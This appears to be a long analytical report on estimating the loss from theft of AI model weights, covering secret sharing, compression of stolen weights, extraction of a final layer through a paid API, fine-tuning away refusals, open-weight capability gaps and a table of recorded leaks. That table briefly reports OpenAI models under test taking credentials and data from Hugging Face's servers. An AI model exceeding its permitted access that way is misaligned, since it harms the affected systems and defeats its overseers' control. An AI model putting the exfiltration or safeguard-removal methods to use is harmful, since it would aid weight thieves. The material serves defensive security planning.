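Let f be the share of the model's bytes that a thief has, and V the share of the full planning loss that follows. Three simple curves are:

- proportional: V = f
- threshold: V = 0 until f reaches some level, then V = 1
- early-rising: V climbs steeply at first, for example V = f^(1/3)

The table applies these curves to the production servers from the four-store example, which have a planning loss of $600 million. It puts the threshold at 80%.

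| Share of the bytes taken | Proportional | Threshold | Early-rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $2.4 million | $0 | $95 million |
| 12.5% | $75 million | $0 | $300 million |
| 50% | $300 million | $0 | $476 million |
| 90% | $540 million | $600 million | $579 million |

Estimates of what an eighth of a model's bytes is worth to a thief range from nothing to $300 million. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, which fits the threshold curve. But an eighth of the bytes could also hold every weight at 2 bits instead of 16, in which case the copy has lost precision but is not missing any weights.

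### Storing weights so that fragments are worthless

A developer can create a threshold deliberately. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide data into shares so that a chosen number of them recovers everything and any smaller number reveals nothing. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the secret is the constant term of a quadratic whose other two coefficients are random. Suppose the secret is 7, the random coefficients are 3 and 2, and the developer keeps only remainders after dividing by 11:

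s(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² (mod 11)

The five stores receive s(1) to s(5), which are 1, 10, 1, 7 and 6. Three points determine a quadratic, so any three stores can work out the secret, 7. Two points fit exactly one quadratic for each possible secret from 0 to 10, so a thief with two shares learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have.

If each store has an independent 2% yearly risk of theft, the chance that a thief gets at least three shares in a year is:

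10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008%

That is about 1 in 13,000. If the same stores held five complete copies, the chance of at least one theft would be 9.6%. The developer could also lose any two of the five shares in fires and still recover the model.

The result assumes that thefts from the five stores are independent. If one administrator's account opens all five and has a 0.5% yearly chance of theft, the total yearly risk rises about 65-fold, to about 0.5%. Thieves can also accumulate shares over time. Over ten years, the chance that they have taken at least three of the five is about 4.6%. A developer can bring this below 0.1% by replacing all the shares every year with new ones for the same secret, because thieves can't combine old shares with new ones to recover it.

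Each share in Shamir's scheme is as large as the secret, so sharing 3.6 TB of weights among five stores would take 18 TB. Encrypting the weights and sharing only the 32-byte key takes less storage. A thief then needs the encrypted file and three shares of the key.

Ronald Rivest's all-or-nothing transform (1997) changes a file so that a thief needs 100% of it to read any of it, and adds almost nothing to the file's size. It encrypts every block with a random key, combines that key with a fingerprint calculated from all the encrypted blocks, and stores the result as a last block. Recovering the key requires the fingerprint, and calculating the fingerprint requires every encrypted block. Anyone with the whole file can reverse the transform, so a developer would still have to encrypt the file with a secret key or keep its pieces in different places.

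Transformed or encrypted files also look like random data, which compression can't shrink. A thief who can reach only the stored file would have to move the full 3.6 TB.

Secret sharing doesn't protect the weights where the model runs, because a machine there has to collect the shares and rebuild the readable weights. An intruder on that machine can copy them without stealing any shares. Secret sharing therefore suits archives, backups and keys, but not production servers. A training cluster also spreads a model over thousands of chips, but this gives much less protection because each chip holds readable weights.

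### When part of the model is missing

A thief with some readable layers can try to train replacements for the others. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) tested this on ResNet-18, a small image classifier with 21 layers. The researchers tried to infer its weights from measurements of a device's power use. Even with 200,000 measurements, ten times as many as an 11-layer network had needed, they could not recover the whole model, but they recovered the early layers with high accuracy.

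The researchers then kept the layers they had recovered, reset the rest to random values, and trained the network on up to 50,000 labelled images. This cost less than training an equivalent model from scratch. Images designed to fool the rebuilt network were also more likely to fool the original, and this likelihood rose with the number of layers recovered.

A fragment therefore had some value well before it was complete, but the tiny network and suitable training data made the researchers' task easier. Someone with half of a leading language model would have to train the other half, which takes a great many chips. The fragment might be worth nothing to a criminal group, but a state with its own data centres might save part of the cost of training, which would put the fragment's value closer to the proportional curve.

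### Compression tests on small models

A thief who compresses a model's weights gets the whole model, but at lower quality. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* starts from the point that a company serving a model needs to unpack its weights quickly, whereas a thief can wait and can repair the model afterwards. The researchers replaced groups of weights with entries from a short shared list, then retrained the model. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column shows how much of the model's margin over guessing survived.

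| Model and retraining | Bits per parameter | MMLU score | Margin over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 1 billion tokens | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 100% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 97% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 95% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B, 50 million tokens | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 100% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 89% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 80% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 52% |

The smaller model lost very little performance when compressed 14-fold, to 1.15 bits per weight. When compressed to the same size with AQLM, an existing method, it scored 23.5, no better than guessing. How much performance survives therefore depends heavily on the compression method.

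The larger model did worse, but it also had only about one-ninetieth as much retraining per parameter, so the tests can't show whether its size or the shorter retraining was responsible. The exam may also overstate how well the compressed copies work. On ordinary web text, the smaller model at 1.15 bits assigned about a third less probability to the correct next token, on average, than the original did.

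The theft scenario in the same paper assumes 32-fold compression, or half a bit per parameter. The closest test, at 0.58 bits per parameter, used a model with about a thousandth as many parameters as the illustrative model.

The paper also reports compressing Llama-3-70B about 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. The researchers judged this result by how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not have the resources to run full evaluations of the compressed model. A small average error in the weights can still ruin a model, because errors in one layer's output carry into the layers after it.

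### Compression tests on larger models

Experiments on larger models in 2026 used different methods, so they are a check on the conclusion but not a replication of the earlier tests. In *NanoQuant*, Chong, Kim and colleagues (2026) compressed two 70-billion-parameter models to 1 bit per weight, ten times as many bits as the 160-fold figure allows. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. It rose from 3.32 to 6.52 for Llama-2-70B and from 2.86 to 11.32 for Llama-3-70B.

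For comparison, the smallest uncompressed models tested from the same families scored 5.47 (Llama 2, 7 billion parameters) and 9.74 (Llama 3, 1 billion). A thief with either 1-bit copy would have had a worse predictor of text than a small model that anyone can download. On short reasoning tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 71.4% to 46.0%. Guessing would score about 37.5%.

This is good evidence against taking the 160-fold figure to describe a usable copy. But it doesn't set a limit on what a determined thief could keep, because Chong and colleagues adjusted the compressed models with only 0.26 million tokens of text, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had nearly 4,000 times as much.

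Headline compression ratios can also mislead. Chong and colleagues reported that their smallest version of Llama-2-70B took up 5.75 GB, a 24-fold reduction. This version uses about two thirds of a bit per parameter, so the 1-bit perplexity of 6.52 does not apply to it. At 0.55 bits per weight, the model's perplexity was 9.82. In *LittleBit*, Lee, Kim and colleagues compressed a 13-billion-parameter model to as little as 0.1 bits per weight, but the memory it needed shrank only about 31-fold instead of 160-fold, probably because some parts stayed at 16 bits.

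Compression methods are improving, so a planner should expect the smallest useful copy to keep shrinking. Seven months after *NanoQuant*, *ShamAN-Q* (Mei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduced perplexity at about 1 bit by 17% on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, though by only 3% on one with 4 billion. *BTC-LLM* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy loss of just 3.1% for a 13-billion-parameter model at 0.8 bits.

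### Short tests miss some of the damage

A planning loss depends on whether the compressed model can still do harmful work, much of which takes many steps. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) used DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks that each take an AI agent about 150 actions and 50 minutes. An earlier 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B had stayed within a point of the original in competition mathematics, but in tests by the software company Unsloth, it solved only 63% as many of the long tasks as the original.

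Kim then compressed the same model with a method that prioritizes the text the model writes while working as an agent. At 2.5 bits, the compressed model solved 46 tasks and the original solved 44, a difference well within chance. At 2 bits, the compressed model solved 33. These results are the best available evidence on useful compressed copies, though they cover only one model and two sets of agent tasks.

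Other abilities also fail at different levels of compression. In *ProQuant* (2026), compressing a Qwen model to 2.5 bits with one method lowered its score on school mathematics only from 96 to 95, but its score on harder mathematics fell from 95 to 40, and on using software tools from 63 to 30. A developer would overestimate what a thief had gained if it tested a compressed copy only with easy questions, and might miss a simpler ability that was still dangerous if it tested only with hard ones.

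*Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives enough data points for one model, Mixtral 8x7B, to draw part of a curve. In the percentages below, a score of 25 on MMLU again counts as guessing.

| Share of original size | Average bits in most of the model | MMLU score | Margin over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 67.9 | 100% |
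| 20% | 3 | 64.8 | 93% |
| 17% | 2.5 | 58.2 | 78% |
| 14% | 2 | 50.3 | 59% |
| 12% | 1.75 | 44.8 | 46% |

A copy compressed to a fifth of the original size keeps nearly all of the score, but compressing it further to an eighth loses half of what remains. Degraded copies do seem to have a threshold, though at a much smaller fraction of the original size than the 80% in the first table, and better compression methods lower it.

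A thief who can take only a limited number of bytes may therefore do better with a degraded copy of a large model than with an exact copy of a small one. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a legitimate version of this choice. To fit a model into 24 GB, its developers compressed most of a 74-billion-parameter model to about 2 bits per weight and retrained it. They argue that starting with the largest possible model gives the best accuracy for a given size. The 1-bit results on the 70-billion-parameter Llama models suggest that this advantage disappears somewhere below 2 bits.

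For planning, 2.5 bits is a better-supported assumption than half a bit. Using it in the formula for exfiltration time raises the result for the text-only service from 187.5 days to about 940. The chance of success falls from 83% to 39%, which is still far too high for a planner to dismiss the scenario.

### One layer taken through a public interface

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside researchers recovered a small part of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, without breaking into any systems. They worked out a nearly exact copy of each model's final layer from answers to ordinary paid queries, for under $20. OpenAI had approved the experiment, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

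A language model's final layer turns the model's internal state, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than that list (GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens), so the scores can't all vary independently. The patterns among them reveal the list's length and, with more queries, the layer itself. The recovered layer matched the original except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

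The length of the list, called the model's width, was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. OpenAI had never confirmed either figure. The researchers also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but agreed not to publish it. They estimated that recovering that model's whole final layer would have cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version. Width is a clue to a model's total size, which developers often keep secret.

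The layer is a tiny part of the model; in the open-weight LLaMA 65B, it would have 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning it. An early-rising curve would put the loss at $95 million for the production servers, which is plainly too high for this layer.

The attack needed an interface that showed the probabilities of likely tokens and let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers warned the affected companies in December 2023, and by March 2024 Google and OpenAI had limited the use of these two features together. This makes the attack much more expensive but not impossible, according to the web page for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Companies that had never let users adjust the likelihood of tokens, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable.

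The same page says that the attack probably can't be extended to the whole model, because it relies on the final layer's simple linear arithmetic. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise judged complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. Interfaces have continued to reveal smaller facts about models. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single query to identify which number format a model used for its scores. Such leaks belong in a security review, but they don't justify assuming that a thief has the model.

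### Defences aimed at the weights themselves

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also tested three defences that alter the weights. One, training the model so that its weights are harder to compress, made compression only 3% to 10% less efficient on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the text-only scenario, this would add 6 to 19 days to the 187.5 days.

Another defence regularly changes the weights into a different set that behaves identically, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. But the researchers found that a thief could convert the pieces back to a common form, and they concluded that the defence was not enough on its own. Adding noise made the conversion less accurate, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and a skilled thief could filter the noise out.

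The most successful defence was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the developer made a copy. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second. The researchers could still read the whole record after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but they did not test the watermark against deliberate attempts to remove it. Heavy compression would also be a hard test, because it changes nearly every weight.

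A watermark does not reduce what a thief can do with the model, so it should not lower the planning loss. It is useful after a theft because, if each store's copy carries a different mark and the model turns up on a public site, the developer can tell which store the copy came from and look for the intruder there first.

### When a partial leak should count as a total loss

Before any theft, a plan should normally assume that the thief will get a complete copy, because a thief who can take part of a model can usually come back for the rest. The exceptions are stores whose design guarantees a limit on what a thief can take, such as one that holds a single secret share. Estimates of what a partial copy is worth are mainly useful after an intrusion, when investigators know how many bytes the thief could have taken. Converting that figure to bits and dividing it by the number of parameters gives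 the most bits per parameter, on average, that the thief's copy of the whole model could contain.

| Data that left, for 1.8 trillion parameters | Bits per parameter | Reasonable assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Over 560 GB | Over 2.5 | Total loss |
| 225 to 560 GB | 1 to 2.5 | Total loss, unless the developer's tests show that the dangerous abilities do not survive |
| Under 225 GB | Under 1 | A badly damaged copy, unless the thief can afford extensive retraining |

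The boundaries come from a few experiments on much smaller models, and they will move as compression improves. The 99 GB in the opening example is 0.44 bits per parameter, which falls in the last row. A criminal group would probably have a poor copy. If the thief may be a state, the developer should assume a total loss until it has compressed its own model to 99 GB, retrained the compressed copy with as much computing power as that state could use, and tested what the copy can still do. Compression need not take long. Chong and colleagues compressed a 70-billion-parameter model in 13 hours on one chip.

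Some leaks should count as total however few bytes they involve. A 100-megabyte adapter is a total loss if it contains the dangerous training and the thief already has the model it modifies. So is a key if the thief has the encrypted file, or a third share if the thief has two and three are enough to rebuild the file. Exact fragments from several sites should count together if one thief could have taken them all. If the intruder may still be inside, the amount taken so far is a poor predictor of the final loss.

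## Experiments on the harm a holder of the weights could do

The harm a thief could do with a complete copy of a model's weights depends on how capable the model is, how easily its safeguards can be removed and how many chips the thief has. It also depends on what the thief wants and what the thief could already do with other models. Researchers can study most of these factors with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one is in much the same position as a thief.

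### Combining the five factors

The planning loss should include only the harm that the theft adds. A simple estimate is:

L = k × (s × D − A)

- D is the harm that a thief with a given purpose could do if the model had no safeguards and chips were unlimited. It combines capability and intent.
- s is the share of that harm still possible after the thief has tried to remove the safeguards.
- A is the harm that the same thief could do, again with unlimited chips, using the best model available elsewhere.
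- k is the share of the full-scale harm that the thief's actual chips allow.

If A is larger than s × D, the loss is zero. The table uses invented figures for three thieves who steal the same model.

| Thief and purpose | D | s | A | k | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service attacking computer networks | $2,000 million | 1 | $1,400 million | 1 | $600 million |
| Criminal group committing fraud | $1,000 million | 1 | $900 million | 0.1 | $10 million |
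| Amateur hacker who can't fully remove the safeguards | $2,000 million | 0.7 | $1,400 million | 0.01 | $0 |

The intelligence service is the worst plausible thief here, so the planning loss is $600 million. That figure is the difference between two large numbers, so small errors in them can change it substantially. If D were $1,800 million, 10% lower, the loss would fall by a third. Safeguards that prevented 10% of the harm would also reduce the loss by a third, so it matters a great deal whether they last.

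The formula suits harms that grow with the number of copies running. A single catastrophic attack, such as the release of a biological weapon, might need only one copy, so k would be close to 1 even for a small group.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an adversary who had skilled staff, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

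The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero with little or no loss of general ability. They then made one version specialised in biology and another in hacking. They compared these with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

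On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version specialised in biology beat the human expert score of about 20%. The specialised version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four other tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

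The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical on a private copy of some software, but they would probably alert the defenders of a live system.

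OpenAI concluded that releasing the model might add a little to the biological abilities already available, and the results contributed to its decision to go ahead.

### Why the test gives only a lower bound

If researchers get a model to do something dangerous, a thief with similar resources could too, but a better-equipped thief might succeed even where the researchers fail. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, and that the hacking set had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model simple tools and did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They also assumed a budget that is modest for a state, since RAND's OC5 attackers can spend up to $1 billion on the theft alone.

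The researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the comparison, so they probably also underestimated what a thief could already do with those models. Both D and A in the formula may therefore be too low, and the study can't show which error is larger.

A result from 2025 is also weak evidence of what a model stolen now could do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 study in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release.

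### Whether safeguards survive continued training

Some developers try to build refusals that are hard to train away. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined 15 methods. Some are meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour, and others to ruin its general abilities if it does learn. The designers of all 15 assumed a limited attack, such as a short period of harmful training, but someone who holds the weights can train for longer.

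The researchers tested six of the methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at three training settings, for 72 runs in all. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.37 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the most aggressive setting, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

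One method, VAA, did better. It kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, but the defense lowered the model's accuracy on general questions from 66% to 43% before the attack began. On Qwen3-8B at the most aggressive setting, harmfulness under VAA peaked at 0.36 and ended at 0.24, while the model's accuracy fell from 46% to 26%, about the level of guessing. A thief would have little use for that damaged copy, but one who had kept the original files could start again with a different approach.

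Each run used the same harmful examples and a single random starting point, and even the longest attack was fairly short, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not last. A planner should set s to 1 for a capable thief unless the developer has tested its own model against prolonged attack.

### The November 2026 framework for open-weight models

Removing dangerous material before training seems to give longer-lasting protection. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call it one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information in a prompt, and partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology material in gpt-oss's training data, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology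 as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction.

Researchers are also trying to confine selected abilities to separate modules that a developer can leave out of a release, but so far they have tried this only in small models. If this works at a larger scale, a developer could store the dangerous module apart from the rest of the model, so that someone who stole one might not get the other.

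The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. It asks developers to judge four things together:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and how people will run the model
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm with it
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do without safeguards
- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand the harm and recover

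Developers then place the model in a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (restricted or staged release) or a red zone (no release). The treatment of capability is the most useful part for planning against theft. Tse and colleagues would assess a model by what a well-resourced person could extract from the weights rather than by how it behaves at release. They say tests like OpenAI's give tighter upper bounds on the worst case. Such tests come closer to the worst case than tests of an unmodified model, but they can't rule out a better attack.

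Tse and colleagues also distinguish between ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The amateur hacker's 0.7 in the table would therefore rise to 1 once anyone published a copy without safeguards.

If a developer honestly places a model in the green zone, theft of that model should add little misuse, since the developer would be willing to give the weights away. A red-zone model that the developer keeps for internal use needs much stronger protection. However, the zones do not provide a dollar figure, and a developer could easily be too optimistic in making the four judgements.

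### How far open-weight models limit the loss

The value of A depends mainly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier when tested on short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

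The gap in general ability is a little smaller. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that it averaged four months. In September, a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated it at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Suppose a stolen model causes $50 million a month more harm than the best open-weight model, until an open-weight model catches up. A theft on the day of release would add $200 million in harm if catching up took four months from release, and $350 million if it took seven. A theft three months after release would add between $50 million and $200 million.

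Safeguards on open-weight models do little to change this comparison. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objection in a joint British and American evaluation.

### When that limit fails

An average gap can hide a large lead in one dangerous skill. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The scores below come from *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

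| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, general computer tasks | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| BioMysteryBench, biology problems | 80.6 | 78.9 | 81.9 |
| ExploitBench, attacks on software flaws | 74.7 | 100 | 91.0 |
| ExploitGym, attacks on software flaws | 20.7 | 42.4 | 34.5 |

On these figures, stealing either closed model would add little for general computer tasks but a lot for breaking into systems. The closed models' scores are labeled "with fallback", which probably means a weaker model handled some requests. A thief would run the stolen model without a fallback, so its real lead could be larger.

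Measuring the gap between open-weight and closed models in months can also mislead when progress is uneven. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The gap could still be only a few months if the closed models improved a great deal in that time.

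Public tests may also overstate what open-weight models can do. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and guessed that it was about six months behind overall.

All of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Someone who steals an unreleased model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, could have a longer lead. The lead would also last longer if open-weight developers became more cautious. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after safety tests.

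The total harm may be substantial even where the added loss is small. Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn that a series of open releases can greatly increase the total risk, even if each adds little to the one before. The likely victims of a stolen model need emergency plans that cover everything the thief could do with it (s × D, scaled by the thief's chips). The difference from open-weight models is more useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing the theft.

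### One copy or a million agents

Kimi K3, the earlier version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a reasonable guide to the hardware a stolen model would need. Its 2.8 trillion parameters fall within what thezvi considers the likely range for Anthropic's largest models, and its files take up 1.56 TB. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports speeds of up to 370 tokens a second for each user on 16 NVIDIA GB300 chips. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, ran the model on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year, which a well-funded criminal group could afford.

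Many harmful tasks would need much less than a year. AISI tested models on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack. An attempt with GLM-5.2 that used 100 million tokens cost about $46 at advertised prices, though the model did not complete the whole attack.

Running a model on a huge scale is a different matter. Suppose, as a rough assumption, that each group of 32 H100s can run 100 AI agents at once. A million agents would then need:

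- groups: 1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000
- chips: 10,000 × 32 = 320,000
- rent: 10,000 × $64 = $640,000 an hour, or $5.6 billion a year

By comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that all of OpenAI's chips together were equivalent to 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. No ordinary criminal group could pay for 320,000 chips, or rent that many without attracting attention.

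Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle controlled 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share at 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, which implies that nearly 6 million are outside the five companies. A state that controlled 6% of those could run the million agents. The shortage of chips therefore restrains criminals much more than it restrains the leading states.

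That restraint weakens as the supply grows and smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year. A planner should therefore revise k at least as often as A.

### Misuse, strategic advantage and commercial value

The formula mainly covers misuse, which harms the public. A theft can also give a rival state or company a strategic advantage and reduce the developer's sales.

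| Kind of loss | Who bears it | A useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The public | Harm beyond what the thief could do with other models |
| Strategic advantage | The developer's country, or the developer if the thief is a competitor | Months of lead lost |
| Commercial value | The developer and its investors | Profit lost as customers leave or prices fall |

The same theft can rank high on one measure and low on another. An intelligence service that kept its copy secret might gain a large strategic advantage while costing the developer almost no sales. A thief who published the weights would probably cause all three losses.

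A state that can already use open-weight models would gain perhaps four to seven months by stealing a released model. The value of those months depends on how the state uses them, for example to attack networks before the defenders are ready or to speed up its own AI research. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss does not help estimate the second benefit, because Wallace and colleagues did not test the model's ability to improve AI systems, judging it to be far from a worrying level.

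Commercial losses may be smaller than developers fear. Tom's Hardware reports that between May and September 2025, closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Open-weight models earned very little there, even though they were free to download and only months behind. Customers were evidently paying for the last few months of progress or for a service they trusted, and a thief selling access to a stolen model could not easily offer such a service. Publishing the weights could do more damage than selling access. If a developer earned $10 billion a year in profit and lost 5% of it for six months, it would lose $250 million.

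The cost of training a model is a poor measure of the loss to plan for, even though the developer already has the figure. After a theft, the developer still has its own copy of the weights, so it can go on selling access without training the model again. The training cost is closer to what the theft saves a thief who would otherwise have trained an equally good model, which a criminal group would never have done.

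The amount of computing used to train a model is an unreliable guide to its capability. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations, while Kimi K2.5, released six months later, took about 5.8 × 10^24, or about 1/86 as many. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's general index, 148.2 against 147.4. The scores are too close to show which model is better, and Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if that figure were ten times too high, Grok 4 would have taken more than eight times as much computing as Kimi K2.5.

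The cost of the last stage of training can be just as misleading. In the four-store example, a developer with a budget like the one in OpenAI's test might spend a few million dollars on the hacking variant, but the variant's planning loss is $300 million higher than the production model's.

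## Recorded leaks, thefts and near misses

Planners have very few real thefts against which to check their estimates of harm. Reuters reported in October 2026 that few thefts of model weights are publicly known. The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed case up to December 2025, and none of the 2026 incidents below is a confirmed theft of weights. The two best-known losses of weights are leaks, in which someone who probably had permission to hold the files passed them on.

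### Two leaks of weights

| Date | What got out | Kind of store | Who was responsible | Spread and known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Meta's LLaMA, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters | Probably a copy that Meta had given to an outside researcher | Unknown | Public file sharing; no large-scale harm publicly traced to it |
| January 2024 | Compressed copies of a Mistral model with 70 billion parameters | A customer's copy | An employee of the customer | Public download; no large-scale harm publicly traced to it |

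In late February 2023, Meta began giving LLaMA to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta said some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it never publicly named the source. It sent takedown notices, but people kept sharing the files. In July 2023, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so any advantage the leak gave people who wanted to misuse a model lasted only a few months.

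A Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face under another name. Within days, Arthur Mensch, the French company's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. He said the copy carried a watermark, but not whether that was how Mistral traced it. Marking each customer's copy differently would help trace a leak like this one.

The most useful part of these cases for a planner today is how the weights got out. Both models probably leaked from copies that the developer had given to someone else, so a list of storage locations that covered only the developer's own data centres would have missed those copies.

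The lack of visible harm from the two leaks is much less useful to a planner. The largest LLaMA model fills 130 GB at 16 bits per parameter, against 3.6 TB for the illustrative model, and neither leaked model could have carried out the long hacking tasks on which researchers now test AI agents. The leakers also seem to have been enthusiasts who wanted to share a model. A planner who used these leaks to estimate the loss from the theft of a current model would therefore miss the worst case, in which a dangerous thief takes a capable model.

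### Losses of code, data and research secrets

The incidents in the next table exposed something other than weights. Some involved no theft at all.

| Date | What got out | Where it was | Who was responsible | Spread and known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | More than 2,000 pages of Google's AI secrets | Google's network | Linwei Ding, an employee | His personal cloud account; prosecutors said he shared secrets with two Chinese companies |
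| 2023 | Details of how OpenAI develops its technology | Staff messaging system | An outside hacker | Unknown |
| March 2026 | Early information about Claude Mythos Preview; later, 500,000 lines of code for the Claude Code application | Anthropic's publishing system and a software package | Anthropic, by mistake | Public |
| April 2026 | Four terabytes of data | Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies | Hackers | Unclear |
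| April 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | A contractor's access | An unauthorised group | Unclear |
| May 2026 | About 5 GB of Mistral's code, by the thieves' account | A system for managing code | The hacking group TeamPCP | Offered for sale |
| July 2026 | Internal datasets and credentials | Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI models under test | No sign of tampering with public models |
| October 2026 (date of charges) | Confidential conversations, according to prosecutors | An OpenAI conference room | A former engineer, according to prosecutors | Unknown |

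Hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, according to Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and was on OpenAI's board in 2023. Four terabytes is slightly more than the size of the illustrative model at 16 bits. The breach shows that hackers can move that much data out of a company in the AI industry, which weakens one argument for complacency about weights. Mercor's defences may have been much weaker than those around a leading model, so the case doesn't show how often such a theft would succeed.

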